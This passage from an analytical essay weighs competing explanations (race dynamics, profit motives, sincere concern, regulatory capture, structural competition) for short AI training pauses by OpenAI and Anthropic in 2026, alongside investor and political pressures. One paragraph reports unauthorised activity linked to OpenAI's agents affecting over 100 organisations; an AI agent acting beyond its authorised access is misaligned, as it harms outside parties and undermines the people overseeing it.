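But antitrust law can't explain why developers did so little by themselves, because a company that decides alone to wait six months has made no agreement with a competitor. The Associated Press reported that Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. Antitrust law also doesn't stop Congress from imposing the same waiting period on every company.

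### The models' predictions

None of the models named a date or a number of weeks in advance, so the predictions in this table are reconstructions.

| Model | Prediction | What happened | Does this set the model apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race game | Developers delay by less than their lead, and rivals don't wait for them | Training pauses lasted from 11 days to about six weeks, and Google kept releasing models | Partly, because it explains the length of the pauses |
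| Profit-seeking firm | A developer pauses when an accident could cost it more than a delay | OpenAI paused after incidents, made repairs and resumed | No, because sincere concern could produce the same pause |
| Sincere belief | People give something up when they see more danger | Coxon left before his options vested, and Amodei changed his mind | Yes for Coxon, only weakly for the companies |
| Self-serving warnings | Companies warn of danger but propose rules that suit them | Anthropic drafted a weak bill but also delayed a model | Partly, because the bill fits and the delay doesn't |
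| Structural competition | One company's pause barely slows the industry | Rivals went on releasing models and no joint limit followed | Not yet, because a few months are too short |

In Armstrong's race game, a leader can take extra precautions only up to a point set by its lead. If American developers are about three months apart, Anthropic's six-week delay used up almost half of that gap and OpenAI's 11 days about an eighth. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's second essay. Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company held back from February to June, is harder to reconcile with the game. By Amodei's account, Anthropic probably gave up much of a lead of several months. He had an interest in making the sacrifice sound large, but if he is right, a developer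 will sometimes give up more than a small part of its lead.

Amodei accepts the game's logic for countries. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Freedom Bunker reports that he puts this lead at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. He also thinks an extra year or two of safety work would greatly reduce the risk. On his figures, democracies acting without China could usually gain no more than a year.

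Axios called the developers' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which only a penalty could hold them to an agreement. If they are in a coordination game instead, outside evaluators might be enough, because each company could see whether the others were waiting. Amodei says evaluators would make promises about pace verifiable, which suggests he hopes the developers are in a coordination game. The lack of a joint limit doesn't show which game they are in, since either could end without one while companies distrust each other and fear antitrust law.

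The model of AI developers as profit-seeking firms would predict OpenAI's September pause. The company had a specific fault that could hurt other businesses, and The Tribune reports that OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Any of them might sue or complain to a regulator. OpenAI stopped, fixed the fault and went back to work. A company whose managers sincerely feared their own models might have done the same, so the pause doesn't show which kind of company OpenAI is.

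A pause to prevent harm that nobody could sue over would be more revealing. Anthropic's 14-day wait comes closest, because it is meant to give researchers time to study a model before the model helps to build its successor. But the wait doesn't slow the company much at present. If a new model would make research 20% faster, working without it for 14 days would lose the company about three days of progress. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would lose it 12 to 18 days. If a future model doubled the speed of research, the progress lost would equal the full length of either wait. Anthropic's rule would therefore slow the company far more just when the rule mattered most, and the company could still drop it.

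Coxon's resignation is hard to explain except by sincere belief. He gave up stock options in a company that was about to go public. Resigning might have brought him a reputation or a new career, but those were far less certain than the options. His case, though, shows only what one employee believed, and his departure left Anthropic with one fewer person who wanted it to stop.

Amodei's change of mind is weaker evidence, but it still counts. Puel (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei thought slowing AI was fundamentally impossible because authoritarian states would carry on regardless. By September he wanted to slow down. China was still a rival, so a model based only on payoffs can't easily explain the change. Amodei says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and the summer's incidents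 had shown him what a stronger model might do. He also says a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers he has in mind.

A sincere fear of AI can also be a reason to keep developing it. Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, wrote that many safety researchers feel trapped. They think that if their companies stop, "less conscientious people take their place", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). To predict what a worried developer will do, an analyst has to know what that developer expects its rivals to do, and the race game describes this better than any account of the developer's sincerity.

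**Self-serving warnings.** Tech Trenches argues for this model mainly from timing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and the second essay appeared 11 days after the company's shares began trading. The blogger admits having no proof that anyone planned this. Such coincidences are easy to find. If a company has a product launch or financing event every 30 days, about two-thirds of dates fall within ten days of one.

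The blogger's better evidence is a draft law that Politico reported in October Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt. It would also have overridden some state rules. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly called for officials to have wider powers to stop training and for states to be free to go further. Anthropic had said soon after the leak that it would revise the part about state law, so it may have changed its position under criticism. But the private proposal was weaker than the public one, as people who think warnings serve the companies would expect.

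The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* repeats the argument that new rules favour established companies, and adds that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is only about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate, but it may be a large sum for Accenture, which would have a reason to keep its client happy.

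On the night the first essay was published, David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, everyone would know they were after regulatory capture. Both companies have since done some of what he asked, but he didn't say how much would be enough, so his test can't show whether he is right about their motives.

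**Structural competition.** METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Tech Trenches, it found that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). At twice the speed, a year of work yields two years' progress at the old rate. A complete six-week stop would reduce that to about 21 months, and Anthropic's pause was only partial because smaller research projects continued. This supports the view that a pause by one company has little effect compared with the forces driving AI progress.

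It doesn't support the stronger claim that companies that pause will lose out to those that don't. An analyst testing that claim would need to see whether Anthropic and OpenAI lost customers, staff or investors to Google over a year or more. Both were still among the leaders at the end of November.

### Why the companies paused, and why so briefly

The pauses disprove the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop by itself. More than 1,000 employees signed a statement close to that claim in July, and OpenAI announced a pause within a month. But none of the training pauses lasted long enough to put a company clearly behind, and six weeks is only about 6% to 12% of the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. He can fairly reply that he asked the whole industry for the remaining time because he thinks one company can't provide it alone.

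Another reading is that Anthropic gave up little by showing restraint. Most of its products arrived on schedule, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its next model, so outsiders could not distinguish a voluntary delay from a technical one. The blogger nevertheless believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because its prospectus told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could lead to lawsuits. The staff transfers seem a larger sacrifice than the delay, because those people could otherwise have been building products. Altman also said that pacing had "significant costs", though he gave no figures.

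A third possibility is that companies paused to avoid lawsuits, bad publicity or harsher laws. Berkowitz thinks putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Congressional elections were 51 days away, data centres were unpopular, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. This explanation fits OpenAI, which had caused the most serious incident and stopped training soon after another one. It fits Anthropic's later delay less well, because Amodei said no safety or security incident had triggered it. Political pressure or a desire to look more responsible than OpenAI could still have influenced him.

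Critics also suspect the leaders of wanting to freeze the race while they were ahead. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier when Amodei made his proposal. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another. If both stop for three months, the gap stays the same and the leader can keep selling the better model. If only the leader stops, the gap disappears. A wish to protect a lead therefore explains why a company might call for a law, but it doesn't explain well why a company would pause alone. It also doesn't explain why Musk endorsed the essay, since his company was not in the lead.

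Fear of legal trouble and concern about the models probably both influenced OpenAI. Concern seems to have mattered more at Anthropic, since there was less the company could be blamed for and it reassigned staff as well as changing its schedule. Neither company has shown that it would accept a large loss.

### What investors wanted

Investors could be the reason the pauses were short. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at valuations of several trillion dollars and needed ever better models to justify them. She cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and argues that developers will have to outpace their competitors to profit from that spending.

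The report doesn't mention any investor who asked a developer to move faster, or any decision that changed because of an investor. It relies on industry insiders, most of them unnamed, and on Kokotajlo, who doesn't believe anyone can scale up AI safely. The Goldman figure shows how much money is at stake across the industry, but not whether shareholders would prefer a model in November or a safer one in January.

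OpenAI's behaviour is some evidence against the report. Ten days before the report appeared, Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. But that decision is also consistent with investor pressure, since a chief executive who expected public shareholders to be patient would have less reason to avoid them. OpenAI also has private investors, and there is no public record of what they said about the pauses.

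The rise in Anthropic's share price on 30 November is limited evidence of what investors thought of the delay. The index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced funds that track those indexes to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the shares were already up about 8% in early trading, but traders who knew that the funds would have to buy could have bought first. Investors could also have read about the delay in the prospectus from 26 October, before they paid $83 a share.
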